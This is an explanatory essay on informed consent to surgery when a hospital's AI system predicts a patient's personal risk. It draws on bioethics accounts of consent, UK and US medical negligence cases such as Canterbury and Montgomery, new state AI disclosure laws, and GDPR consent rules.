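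The understanding requirement has a different source. Suppose a doctor asks to take some blood, and the patient mishears and thinks she is asking about the traffic. If he says "yes", he hasn't consented to the needle. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) conclude that a person must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to.

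Consent changes what one person may do to another, so a patient having blood drawn has to know what he is permitting, namely that this doctor may put a needle in his arm and remove a little blood. He doesn't have to know the risks or the purpose. In the same way, someone can lend a friend a car for an hour without knowing why the friend needs it.

Millum and Bromwich argue that researchers have a duty to help people make good decisions, separate from the duty to obtain valid consent. In their example, Billy has epilepsy that drugs don't control and is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. His doctor goes through the procedures with him, but Billy stares out of the window and barely skims the form. Even if his consent is valid, it may be wrong to enrol him because of this separate duty. It is less strict than the duty to obtain valid consent, but it grows with the stakes, so the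 researchers may have to test what Billy has understood before implanting something in his brain, though they might not need to for a harmless study.

On this account, our patient can validly consent to her operation without knowing how the system reached 9%, and even without having taken in the number. But her consent is in doubt if the surgeon has seen the 9% and quotes only the 2% average, which would have been honest before he ran the system. Any relevant information he gets from the system adds to what he must tell her.

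Disclosure needs some limit, because a system could produce hundreds of forecasts about her. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* points out that consent forms are already so long that patients rarely read or understand them. Relevance rules out most of the forecasts, since few could change her mind. The condition about what she would expect to hear is less reliable. If she doesn't know that the hospital predicts how she will react to different ways of putting the news, she won't expect the surgeon to mention it. Taken literally, the condition would let hospitals disclose less when the public knew less about their systems. It would be better to ask what she would expect the surgeon to tell her if she knew such forecasts existed.

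### A forecast that nobody has read

Suppose the system calculated the 9% overnight and added it to her record, but the surgeon never opened that page. He tells her 2% in good faith.

Millum and Bromwich discuss a similar case, in which a researcher hasn't heard of a serious risk that several prominent journals have recently reported. She doesn't mention it, and the participant consents. They conclude that her omission doesn't invalidate his consent, because she knew no more about the risk than he did and so couldn't use it to control him. Her failure is that she hasn't kept up with her field. By the same reasoning, our patient's consent would be valid, and her complaint against the surgeon would be that he was incompetent.

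*Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) offers a theory that supports the opposite view, beginning with an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut across the site is injured. Whether the officials can defend themselves by saying he chose to walk there depends partly on whether they took reasonable steps to warn him. Similarly, a surgeon can't rely on a patient's agreement if she gave it because he failed in his duty to inform her.

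This duty covers only what the consent-seeker can reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty imagines a researcher who gives a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knows that radioactivity is dangerous, and another who does so in 2000 and conceals the danger. Only the researcher in 2000 has breached the duty. Our surgeon hasn't concealed anything, but he can reasonably be expected to read his patient's record. If she would have refused had she known about the 9%, her consent is invalid. If she would have agreed anyway, it can still be valid, although he was negligent.

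Dougherty's approach works better here. If a surgeon's ignorance of the forecasts kept patients' consent valid, a hospital could use the forecasts for its own planning, hide them from its surgeons and still get valid consent from every patient. Millum and Bromwich could avoid this result by treating the hospital as the party seeking consent, since it would then be withholding information it had. But they would have to explain what it means for a hospital to know something, and it is odd to say that a hospital knows a number none of its staff has seen.

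Sometimes there is no forecast because nobody ran the system. Dougherty allows that a consent-seeker may not have to take steps that are too burdensome. Expecting a surgeon to run a model that the hospital already owns and has checked is much more reasonable than expecting a small clinic to build one before each operation. So as these tools become ordinary, surgeons may acquire a duty to use them, and the validity of their patients' consent could depend on whether they do.

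### A forecast that nobody can explain

Now suppose the surgeon tells her about the 9% but can't say where it comes from. Several accounts of consent require more understanding than Millum and Bromwich's does, and an unexplained figure might seem not to satisfy them.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treat valid consent as autonomous authorisation. The patient must understand what the procedure is, what it is for, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. She can learn this from any source, so a patient who has a better model at home than the hospital has may need to hear nothing from the surgeon. As Millum and Bromwich describe the theory, she must understand the facts she would consider relevant to her decision. For many patients, the size of the risk would be enough. But a patient who would never trust an unexplained estimate also needs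 to know that nobody can explain the system's estimate.

The case of the honest researcher is a problem for this theory, because the participant would certainly have considered risk C relevant. Taylor also rejects the theory's starting point in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. He argues that ignorance can undermine a person's consent without making her decision any less autonomous.

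Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a waiver. A patient who agrees to surgery sets aside her claim that others not cut her, but only for this operation. She does this by communicating with the surgeon. Dougherty reports that, on Manson and O'Neill's view, the communication must succeed, so she must understand what the surgeon is required to disclose. A printout of the system's calculations would not give her that understanding. But she and the surgeon can both understand that about nine in a hundred such patients have a complication, that the hospital has checked this against its records, and that neither of them knows why the figure is so high. If they do, their communication has succeeded, unless he has a duty to explain what he doesn't know himself.

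Dougherty reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A patient can sometimes accept the risk of going ahead without understanding something, if the surgeon has explained it as well as he reasonably can and she has tried and failed to follow. She needs to know roughly how likely and how bad the possible bad outcomes are. For example, a surgeon may convey that side effects are common and minor but not what they are. A bare figure of 9%, with some idea of how serious the complication is, gives her that sort of knowledge.

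But there are some things a person can't choose to remain ignorant of. In another of Dougherty's examples, mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers to do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. The medic can also prop up the structure with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. They have no common language, so the medic mimes pulling, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

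The medic has done everything possible to explain. The refugee knows what the medic proposes to do, and the medic isn't unfairly withholding anything, so Millum and Bromwich's conditions seem to be met. Dougherty nevertheless thinks the consent is invalid. The refugee would have to know about the major risks and the alternatives to be in a good enough position to choose, even though nobody can convey them. The medic should therefore do whatever is best for the refugee. A thumbs-down would matter more, because a refusal can count even when the person understands too little to consent.

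A surgeon could be in the medic's position when a system uses thousands of measurements to compare four treatments for our patient and recommends one. If the surgeon can tell her the rough risks and benefits of each, she can accept the recommendation without understanding the reasons for it. If he can tell her only which treatment the system recommends, her agreement isn't enough on Dougherty's account. He would have to act in her best interests, and the recommendation might be his only evidence of what those interests are.

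In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2003), the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues that if a reliable independent assessment finds that a trial's direct benefits outweigh its risks, an ignorant decision to join should be treated the same as an ignorant decision to stay out. A well-tested system might one day provide such an assessment. But whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends partly on how much the person minds each outcome. A violinist and a retired judge may feel differently about a treatment that saves a hand but leaves it stiff.

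### A system that changes after she agrees

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (Steinberg, 2024) raises a different problem. Some AI systems change how they work over time, so when a user consents, nobody can know what they are agreeing to for the future. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance. Suppose our patient agrees to let a system monitor her at home after the operation. In March it warns the nurses about signs of infection, but by September, after several rounds of retraining, it also estimates how much alcohol she drinks.

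Our patient may not know what she is allowing the system to do, which is one of the three things Millum and Bromwich say she must understand. This is harder to excuse than ignorance of risk C, because the man in the drug trial knew what the researcher was going to give him and only didn't know what it might do.

Dougherty's discussion of surprises suggests how far our patient's consent extends. Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, and Cameron agrees. Cameron has plausibly consented to anything people normally have in mind when they agree to a surprise, but not to a punch. By the same reasoning, our patient has consented to better warnings about infection. She hasn't consented to estimates of her drinking, even if the terms she accepted mention "future improvements".

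Steinberg notes that radical ignorance also exists outside AI, in situations where people seem able to give informed consent, and argues that institutions account for the difference. If the right institutional conditions protect people's autonomy, their consent can be valid without being perfectly informed. Surgery seems to be a good example. A patient can't know what her surgeon will have to decide while she is unconscious, but he can lose his licence, and colleagues review his work. But the validity of a person's consent would then depend on things she can't easily check, such as whether anyone reviews the monitoring system's updates.

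People already accept terms they haven't read, and *Online consent* argues that most scholars are wrong to regard such uninformed agreement as deficient. Bromwich and Millum describe a similar case in medicine, in which Dawn, who has asthma, gets bored with a clear consent form after two minutes, goes back to watching television and signs up for the study anyway. They think her consent may be valid because she had a fair opportunity to understand. Dawn had that opportunity because she could have read the form, but nobody can read a description of what a system will do after changes that its developers haven't made yet.

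### Experiences that no forecast can convey

Even a surgeon who could explain every forecast would leave out what it will be like for the patient to live with the result. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences both teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and change what she cares about most. Her best-known example is becoming a parent.

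Paul argues that people evaluate an experience by imagining themselves living through it. They can't do this reliably for an experience unlike any they have had. Even if they could, they wouldn't know whether to judge it by the values they have now or those they would have afterwards. They therefore can't work out which option is best for them, at least when the decision depends on what the experience is like.

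A better predictor solves only part of this problem. The research on dialysis showed that other patients' reports can be a better guide to a person's future mood than her own imagination. A system might tell our patient that 85 out of 100 people like her were glad they had the operation. She wouldn't learn from this what their lives are like, and some of them may be glad only because the operation changed what they wanted. For the same reason, a low rate of regret doesn't show that the patients understood what they were agreeing to.

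In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) argues that this kind of ignorance does limit consent to psychotherapy that uses drugs such as psilocybin. Patients need to understand a treatment to judge whether it fits their values, but the relevant facts are inaccessible until they have taken the drug. Jacobs concludes that they can't give informed consent to the transformative part of the treatment, and that agreeing to it always involves "a significant leap of faith".

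Smith and Sisti (2021) argue that a partial idea of a psychedelic experience is enough for consent, because people validly consent to marriage, new jobs and ordinary psychotherapy without being able to imagine them fully. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, doubts the comparison. People can leave a job, and psychotherapy is usually slow enough for them to stop if they don't like how it is changing them. But a single psychedelic session can change someone permanently, and very little in ordinary life resembles it.

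Villiger still thinks that patients can often consent, because they know what they want to escape. Someone with severe depression knows that she wants it to end, and she may also know that the treatment is effective. She can choose it for that reason even if she can't imagine the session. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that the treatment works, and when he wrote, only two phase 2 trials (mid-sized tests of whether a treatment works) had been published. A better predictor would help, because it could give her the chance of recovery for patients like her instead of an average. The argument is weaker for someone with mild symptoms and a life she mostly likes, because she has more to lose if her values change.

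Millum and Bromwich don't think valid consent requires knowing what an experience will be like. In one of their examples, Ezra has sex for the first time and finds it less magical than films had led him to expect. He couldn't have known beforehand what it would be like, but they consider his consent valid because he knew what his partner was proposing to do. They think the understanding requirement ensures that a person knows what he is permitting, while Jacobs thinks it also has to let him judge whether the choice is right for him.

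Jacobs's standard is hard to apply consistently. If patients can't consent to a transformative treatment, doctors presumably shouldn't give it to them, so a rule meant to protect patients' choices would remove one. Refusing may be no better informed, since a person deaf from birth who turns down a cochlear implant doesn't know what hearing is like either. The debate now includes abortion, which the philosopher Joona Räsänen describes as transformative in an article that Sakr (2025) discusses. But pregnancy and parenthood are transformative too. If not knowing what an experience is like invalidated consent, a pregnant woman could not give informed consent either to having an abortion or to continuing the pregnancy.

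## Medical law: what must be disclosed once a prediction exists

When a patient sues over a risk nobody told her about, American and British courts usually treat the claim as one of negligence. They therefore focus much more on what the doctor should have said than on how much the patient understood. The main disagreement has been over whether doctors or patients set the standard for disclosure.

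### From the doctor's standard to the patient's

In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court applied the older test, requiring doctors to make "those disclosures which a reasonable medical practitioner would make". *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that American states are split roughly evenly between this test and one based on what a patient would want to know.

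The leading case for the patient's standard is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, operated on his spine without telling him that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice because it might deter patients from surgery they needed.

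The judges doubted that doctors had any settled custom about disclosure, and they worried that courts would mistake its absence for a custom of silence. They thought a rule based on custom would let doctors decide how much patients could know. They held instead that a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's situation, as far as the doctor knew or should have known it. They set no minimum percentage, so even a very small chance of death may be material. A doctor needn't mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection. Whether Spence should have disclosed the 1% risk was a question for a jury, and at the retrial the jury found against Canterbury.

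In Britain, the House of Lords kept a version of the professional standard in *Sidaway* (1985), another case of paralysis after spinal surgery, where the risk was below 1%. The court relied on the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did. Lord Diplock argued that hearing about risks could only put a patient off treatment that her doctor thought she should have. Lord Scarman disagreed and wanted a test like *Canterbury*'s.

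Thirty years later, the UK Supreme Court largely adopted Scarman's view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting a large baby. The risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth was 9–10% among diabetic mothers. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this, because serious injury to the baby was rare and she thought women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy after losing some or all of his oxygen supply for 12 minutes.

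The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. It kept the reasonable-person test from *Canterbury* but added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would likely find it significant. The addition came from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), in which surgery put a woman's only good eye at risk.

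### Is the 2% average still enough?

Montgomery's risk was almost the same as our patient's, and it was also a figure for a subgroup, diabetic mothers. Quoting the rate for all mothers would have been little use when McLellan knew that Montgomery was diabetic. Similarly, a reasonable person in our patient's position has her records and scans, and 9% is the right figure for such people if the system is well calibrated. The 2% average is still true, but it mostly describes other people. On either version of the patient's standard, a surgeon who believes the 9% and quotes only the 2% has very probably failed to disclose a material risk.

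How far a patient's risk exceeds the average also matters. The UK Supreme Court cited *Wyatt v Curtis* (2003), which concerned a risk of about 1% that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause brain damage in the baby. The judge in that case observed that a doctor might think this risk insubstantial, but a mother might care that it doubled the background risk. Our patient's predicted risk is more than four times the average. If she has also told the surgeon that she would accept a risk of up to 5%, the figure is material to her even if most people would go ahead at 9%.

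Under the professional standard, whether a surgeon must disclose a prediction depends on what other surgeons do with such predictions. Cohen points out that a new technology has no established practice for a court to consult. Surgeons could keep quoting averages for years because other surgeons quote them.

Even in Britain, doctors keep a good deal of control over what patients are told. *Montgomery* treats identifying the risks of an operation as a matter of medical expertise, but not deciding whether to tell the patient about them. The Court of Appeal turned this distinction into a two-stage test in *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018). A court first uses professional standards to decide which risks the doctor knew or should have known about, and then decides for itself whether those risks were material.

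Whether our patient's risk is really 9% is a question for the first stage. If the surgeon has good reason to think that the system overestimates the risk for patients like her, and responsible colleagues would agree, he may be entitled to tell her the risk is 2%. This defence will sometimes be respectable, because Li and colleagues found that models with similar overall performance can give the same patient very different risks. A lawsuit might therefore be mostly about whether he had grounds for disbelieving the system, rather than whether a 9% risk matters.

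He also has to explain what the 9% risk refers to. In *Montgomery*, the lower courts concentrated on grave injury to the baby, which was rare. The Supreme Court replied that the baby's shoulders getting stuck is itself an emergency and can injure the mother. A system that predicts "major complications" may combine a treatable infection and a stroke in one figure, and our patient may feel very differently about the two. Giving her a printout of everything the system calculated wouldn't help, because the court said that a doctor can't fulfil his duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical information. He could say that about two in a hundred patients have a complication, but that a system the hospital has tested estimates the risk for people like her at about nine in a hundred, and then describe the complications.

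### Seen, overruled, unread or never run

In *Montgomery*, McLellan used ultrasound to predict the baby's birth weight, and she would have offered a caesarean if the estimate had been more than 4 kg. Her estimate was 3.9 kg. But that was for 38 weeks, and she planned to induce labour five days after that, when the estimate would have been over 4 kg. She also ignored the scan's 10% margin of error, because allowing for it would have meant "sectioning virtually all diabetics", and she ordered no further scan because the results were making Montgomery anxious. The baby weighed 4.25 kg. The Supreme Court decided the case on the undisclosed risk and not on these choices, but the choices had influenced what McLellan told Montgomery.

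A surgeon who reads the system's 9% prediction and overrules it may have a defence at the first stage of *Duce*, but he might still have to tell the patient about the disagreement. Cohen notes that overruling a system can mean anything from ignoring a piece of information to departing from a default, which would require the surgeon to consult a committee. A reasonable patient may not care that her surgeon dismissed an automatic message, since doctors dismiss many. She would be more likely to care if the hospital normally followed the system and he was making an exception for her.

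If the figure is in the patient's record and the surgeon never opens the page, his ignorance doesn't necessarily protect him, because *Duce* covers risks he should have known about. The law is closer to Dougherty's view than to Millum and Bromwich's, although a court would ask whether the surgeon was negligent and could answer that without ruling on whether the patient's consent was valid. He could still escape liability if responsible surgeons don't read such pages either.

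The hospital may also be at fault. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), a Utah hospital let staff use a ventilator that a company had brought in for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed while staff were moving an injured child, who died soon afterwards. An appeals court held that hospitals authorising unfamiliar equipment should have their own duty to obtain informed consent. By this reasoning, a hospital that introduces an unfamiliar predictive system couldn't leave all the explaining to its surgeons. But Cohen says the decision has had little influence.

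If nobody runs the system, the professional standard applies even in Britain, because choosing tests is a matter of clinical judgement. A surgeon is probably not liable for failing to use the system as long as other responsible surgeons don't use it either. This gives cautious hospitals a bad incentive to leave the system off, since running it creates a figure that the surgeon may have to disclose. The incentive would weaken only once such systems were so common that failing to use one was negligent.

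### Which alternatives she hears about

*Montgomery* requires doctors to discuss reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgement. Mr McCulloch, who was 39, went into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't tell him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was no longer in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of opinion supported her decision.

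The family lost. The court imagined a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and judges only four reasonable. He must explain those four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, but he needn't mention the other six if responsible medical opinion supports ruling them out. The judges worried, among other things, about overloading patients and about requiring doctors to describe treatments they consider inappropriate.

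So a patient has much stronger rights to information about the options on her doctor's list than about how he drew it up. Suppose a system ranks ten treatments for our patient and puts first one that her surgeon considers unreasonable. He needn't tell her about it if responsible colleagues would also reject it. It is more worrying if the system shows the surgeon only four of the ten, and he discusses those with her in good faith. *McCulloch* protects a doctor who uses clinical judgement to narrow the list, and it is hard to see how the surgeon has used any on treatments he never saw.

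### Proving that the silence mattered

Even if the surgeon should have mentioned the 9%, our patient may not win a claim. In the United States, she must show that the undisclosed complication occurred and harmed her, and that disclosure would have led to a different decision. If a hospital tells 100 patients with a 9% risk that their risk is 2%, about 91 of them will have no complication and therefore no claim of this kind, although the hospital misinformed all 100 equally.

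The other nine must show that the correct figure would have changed the decision. The judges in *Canterbury* asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, so that the answer wouldn't depend on the testimony of an injured patient, who may be bitter and will be judging with hindsight. The D.C. Circuit repeated in *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978) that the claimant must show that the failure to disclose led to the injury.

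This objective test disadvantages people with unusual priorities. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a patient may refuse treatment "for any reason that appeals to him". But our patient loses her case if she would have refused at any risk above 5% and the jury thinks a prudent person would have accepted 9%.

The court in *Montgomery* had to decide what Montgomery herself would have done if she had been told of the risk. The trial judge had rejected her testimony that she would have asked for a caesarean. The Supreme Court relied mainly on the evidence of her obstetrician, McLellan, who had said that Montgomery, like any diabetic patient, would have requested one if told. McLellan had not disclosed the risk because she predicted this response, and the court then used her prediction as evidence that the nondisclosure had caused the injury.

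A hospital that used software to predict patients' responses would keep written evidence of the same kind. If its system recorded an 80% chance that our patient would refuse on hearing about the 9%, her lawyers could use the record to show that the figure was material and that disclosing it would probably have changed her mind.

Another obstacle is that our patient's surgeon mentioned the complication but understated its likelihood, whereas Canterbury and Montgomery hadn't heard about the risk at all. The surgeon could argue that he disclosed the risk and got only the number wrong. That argument seems weak, because the likelihood of an injury is part of what makes the risk material, but neither case settles the point.

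### Using AI, explaining it and passing on its prediction

A surgeon could have three separate duties: to tell the patient that he used AI, to explain the system's risks and limits, and to tell her what it predicted. He can do any one of these without the others. For example, he could tell her that he used AI without mentioning the 9% it predicted.

The duty to pass on the prediction has the firmest legal basis, at least where courts use the patient's standard. A patient's chance of a complication is the kind of information doctors already have to disclose, and it is no less relevant when software calculates it.

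A duty to disclose the use of AI has much weaker support. Cohen describes a doctor who recommends prostate surgery after an AI system has recommended it. She explains the operation thoroughly but doesn't mention the system. As he reads American case law, she generally wouldn't be liable. Doctors also draw on journal articles, half-remembered lectures and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to list these.

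He looks for cases that might support the opposite answer. Courts have found doctors liable when someone other than the promised surgeon operated, so a patient might complain that a computer had secretly replaced her doctor. This argument is most convincing when the doctor adopts the system's recommendations automatically. In *Moore v. Regents*, the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose research or financial interests that may affect his judgement. That rule might cover a system a hospital bought to save money, but not one it bought to improve care. A few courts also require doctors to disclose inexperience, though most don't.

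A patient might have a better claim to disclosure if the system were opaque. But Cohen notes that doctors prescribe aspirin without explaining how it works, and a doctor can have good evidence that a system is reliable without understanding it. He thinks the argument for disclosure is strongest when that evidence is missing. A doctor who lies to a patient who asks about the use of AI could also be liable, but few patients know to ask. Some states limit the informed consent doctrine to surgery and other invasive procedures. In *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, Cohen and Slottje (2024) still find it unclear how American law applies to AI, and suggest building on shared decision-making between doctor and patient.

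The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that doctors have no ethical duty to disclose their use of AI either. He is still critical of the technology, and his *Data over dialogue* (2023), which includes a chapter on disclosure, maintains that medical AI is more likely to damage the relationship between doctors and patients than to improve it. In a later article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, he rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose: that AI creates risks patients should know about, that patients have a right to know about its use, that its use is material to their decisions, and that their autonomy requires disclosure. He also warns that mandatory disclosure could help those responsible for a badly used system avoid blame.

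His conclusion seems right for a system that only reminds the surgeon to order a blood test. It is less convincing for the 9% figure, because our patient has to decide how much to trust it, and it helps her to know whether it came from tested software, a published study or the surgeon's impression.

The case for disclosure is also stronger when no doctor checks the result. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. The software may classify patients before any clinician has looked at the image, and patients don't learn that software classified them or how often it is wrong. Brown and Yamoah want patients to know that an autonomous system is involved and to be able to ask for a human check. Disclosure alone would do little for a patient whose clinic has no one to check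 the X-ray.

### The system's own risks

Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, discusses three dangers of opaque AI systems, namely cyberattacks, bias, and a mismatch between the patient's circumstances and the system's assumptions. He argues that doctors must disclose such a danger when it is serious and likely enough.

Kiener's example of a cyberattack is someone making tiny changes to a scan, invisible to a doctor, so that the software classifies healthy tissue as cancerous. American courts have often required doctors to disclose only risks "inherent" in a procedure, which seems to exclude crime. Kiener replies that this sort of attack leaves the software intact and exploits the way it normally works, so the vulnerability is inherent. But his evidence on likelihood is mostly about other attacks on hospitals, such as data theft and shutdowns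 of their computers. It doesn't show that altered scans are common enough to affect a reasonable patient's decision.

Kiener argues that doctors should disclose a system's biases even though they needn't disclose their own, because patients already know doctors are fallible but tend to trust machines too much. *Race in the Machine* similarly argues that in American medicine, patients of colour should learn during the consent process that a system probably reflects the unequal care such patients have received in the past.

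The danger most relevant to our patient is a mismatch. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk was trained on patients who got intensive care, and the surgeon's system may likewise base its estimate on treatment she won't get. Doctors don't usually warn patients that the research behind a risk estimate may be flawed, but Kiener thinks personalised estimates are different. On this view, doctors should tell patients that an estimate is personal, partly because people tend to assume that general risks apply to others, and should then also explain how it could be wrong. This argument is persuasive, and the explanation would take only a sentence or two.

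Kiener has another, more troubling argument for disclosing bias. A doctor is responsible when their own prejudice harms a patient, but he argues that an AI system's bias is a risk inherent in the procedure. On his view, a patient who validly consents takes responsibility for that risk, at least if the doctor met professional standards, so she has to know about the bias.

In a Bioethics Today editorial, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London argue that disclosure can't absolve a hospital that uses AI without adequate evidence that it is safe, effective and fair. They compare a mental health chatbot, which a patient can choose to use or avoid, with software that watches every patient's record for signs of sepsis, which neither patients nor doctors can usually switch off. Consent makes sense for the chatbot, but only after the hospital has established that it works.

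Kiener's exception for doctors who fall below professional standards narrows the disagreement, but Spector-Bagdady and London have the better rule for hospitals. If our patient's hospital has never checked the system on people of her age and background, warning her that it "may be biased" makes her responsible for a problem she can't measure or fix. The hospital should check the system or stop using it. Once the hospital has checked it, the surgeon can tell her about its remaining limits.

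### What the new statutes require

American state legislatures have concentrated on requiring disclosure to patients that AI is being used, the duty with the weakest support in case law. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The clinic or hospital must disclose that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt.

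Texas went further with Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, to review the AI-generated records and tell patients that they use AI. Another Texas law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI by the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that requires therapists to get written consent before using AI to help with sessions they record or transcribe.

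These statutes would do little for our patient. The California law doesn't cover a surgeon who reads out a risk score himself, and a model that only calculates risks may not count as generative AI. In Texas, he could comply with the AI laws by telling her that he uses AI, without mentioning the 9%. She would still have to rely on the ordinary law of informed consent to get the number.

### Patients who may be better off not knowing

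Doctors may sometimes withhold a risk to protect the patient, under an exception called therapeutic privilege. In *Canterbury*, the judges allowed this when disclosure would leave a patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, would complicate treatment or might cause psychological damage. They said the exception must stay narrow, because otherwise it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". The UK Supreme Court likewise allows withholding only if the doctor reasonably thinks disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health.

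Both courts held that doctors may not withhold information to stop a patient from refusing treatment. So the surgeon can't justify hiding the 9% from our patient by pointing to a forecast that she will decline the operation if she hears it. The surgeon might be justified if the system forecasts that the news will cause a severe psychiatric crisis. But bad news upsets most people, so a hospital with a system that predicts distress could claim this exception for many patients. To keep the exception narrow, courts would need to require evidence that disclosure would seriously harm the particular patient, and a high anxiety score shouldn't be enough.

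The patient can also choose not to know. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor needn't discuss risks with someone who makes it clear that she would prefer not to. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine goes further by protecting a person's wish not to be told information collected about her health, which is often called the right not to know.

Prediction makes this right harder to use. If the surgeon waits until he has seen a worrying figure before asking our patient whether she wants to know her personal risk, the question itself gives her a hint. He could avoid this by asking every patient before running the system. He would also need to ask about each kind of forecast separately, because someone who doesn't want to hear about complications may still want to know her chance of walking normally afterwards. And if she declines the figure but he recommends against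 surgery because of it, she may guess what it was.

Some patients would prefer that nobody calculated a prediction about them. Informed consent law gives them little help, because it mainly protects people from treatment they haven't agreed to, and a hospital can run a model on existing records without touching anyone.

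## Data protection: consenting to what can be inferred

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, a hospital needs a legal basis to run a model on a patient's records, because doing so processes her personal data. The GDPR covers "profiling", the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict her health or behaviour. So data protection law, unlike the law of negligence, applies to the calculation itself, even if nobody operates on her.

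### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what a person wants, and Article 7 adds conditions. Consent is less likely to be free if a company withholds a service until the customer agrees to processing that the service doesn't need. It is specific only if she can agree to one purpose and refuse another. It is unambiguous only if she does something to give it, and in *Planet49* (2019) the EU's Court of Justice held that failing to untick a pre-ticked box isn't enough. The company must be able to prove that she agreed. She must be able to withdraw her consent at any time, as easily as she gave it.

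The GDPR's preamble says that for consent to be informed, a person should know at least who is using her data and for what purposes. That is much less than *Montgomery* requires of doctors, who must explain what might happen to the patient. A company can often satisfy the GDPR by explaining what it intends to do with the data.

Many organisations don't need consent, because it is only one of six legal bases in Article 6. Others include a contract with the person that requires the processing, and the organisation's "legitimate interest", unless the person's interests and rights override it. For health data, Article 9 also requires explicit consent or another specific exception, one of which covers medical diagnosis and treatment. The hospital can therefore probably calculate our patient's 9% without asking her, although it must tell her how it uses her records. A supermarket that wanted to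 predict her illnesses from her shopping would probably need her explicit consent.

### Who reads the notice

Hardly anyone reads privacy notices, and reading them all would be impractical. In 2008, before most people had smartphones, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor) estimated that a typical American would need about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the policy of every website she visited.

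In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to sign up for a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but 74% of the students skipped it using a "quick join" option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which included clauses about passing data to employers and the US National Security Agency, and about handing over a first-born child as payment. Almost all the students (98%) missed these clauses. Students in an experiment may be less careful than people signing up for a real service, but adults in general admit to similar habits. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them.

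Most people also know too little about the data business to fill in what they skipped. In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), Joseph Turow and colleagues gave about 2,000 adults 17 true-or-false statements about how companies use personal data and what the law allows. More than three-quarters got nine or fewer right.

The design of a consent request also influences the answer. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and judged that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In a small experiment with 40 people, they also found that moving the "reject" button off the first page raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though the data and its uses stayed the same.

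Millum and Bromwich argue that consent can be valid even if the person didn't read the notice, as long as they had a fair opportunity to understand it, as Dawn did with her study form. One short, clear privacy notice might give people that opportunity, but notices that take 244 hours a year to read don't, even if each notice would be reasonable on its own.

### What a careful reader would still miss

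In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove included the problem of scale in a wider critique of what he calls "privacy self-management". Under this approach, the law gives people rights such as notice, access and consent, and leaves them to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use of their data. Some of his objections are about people's limitations. They don't read the notices, don't understand them, or understand them but choose badly. Better notices might help with all of these.

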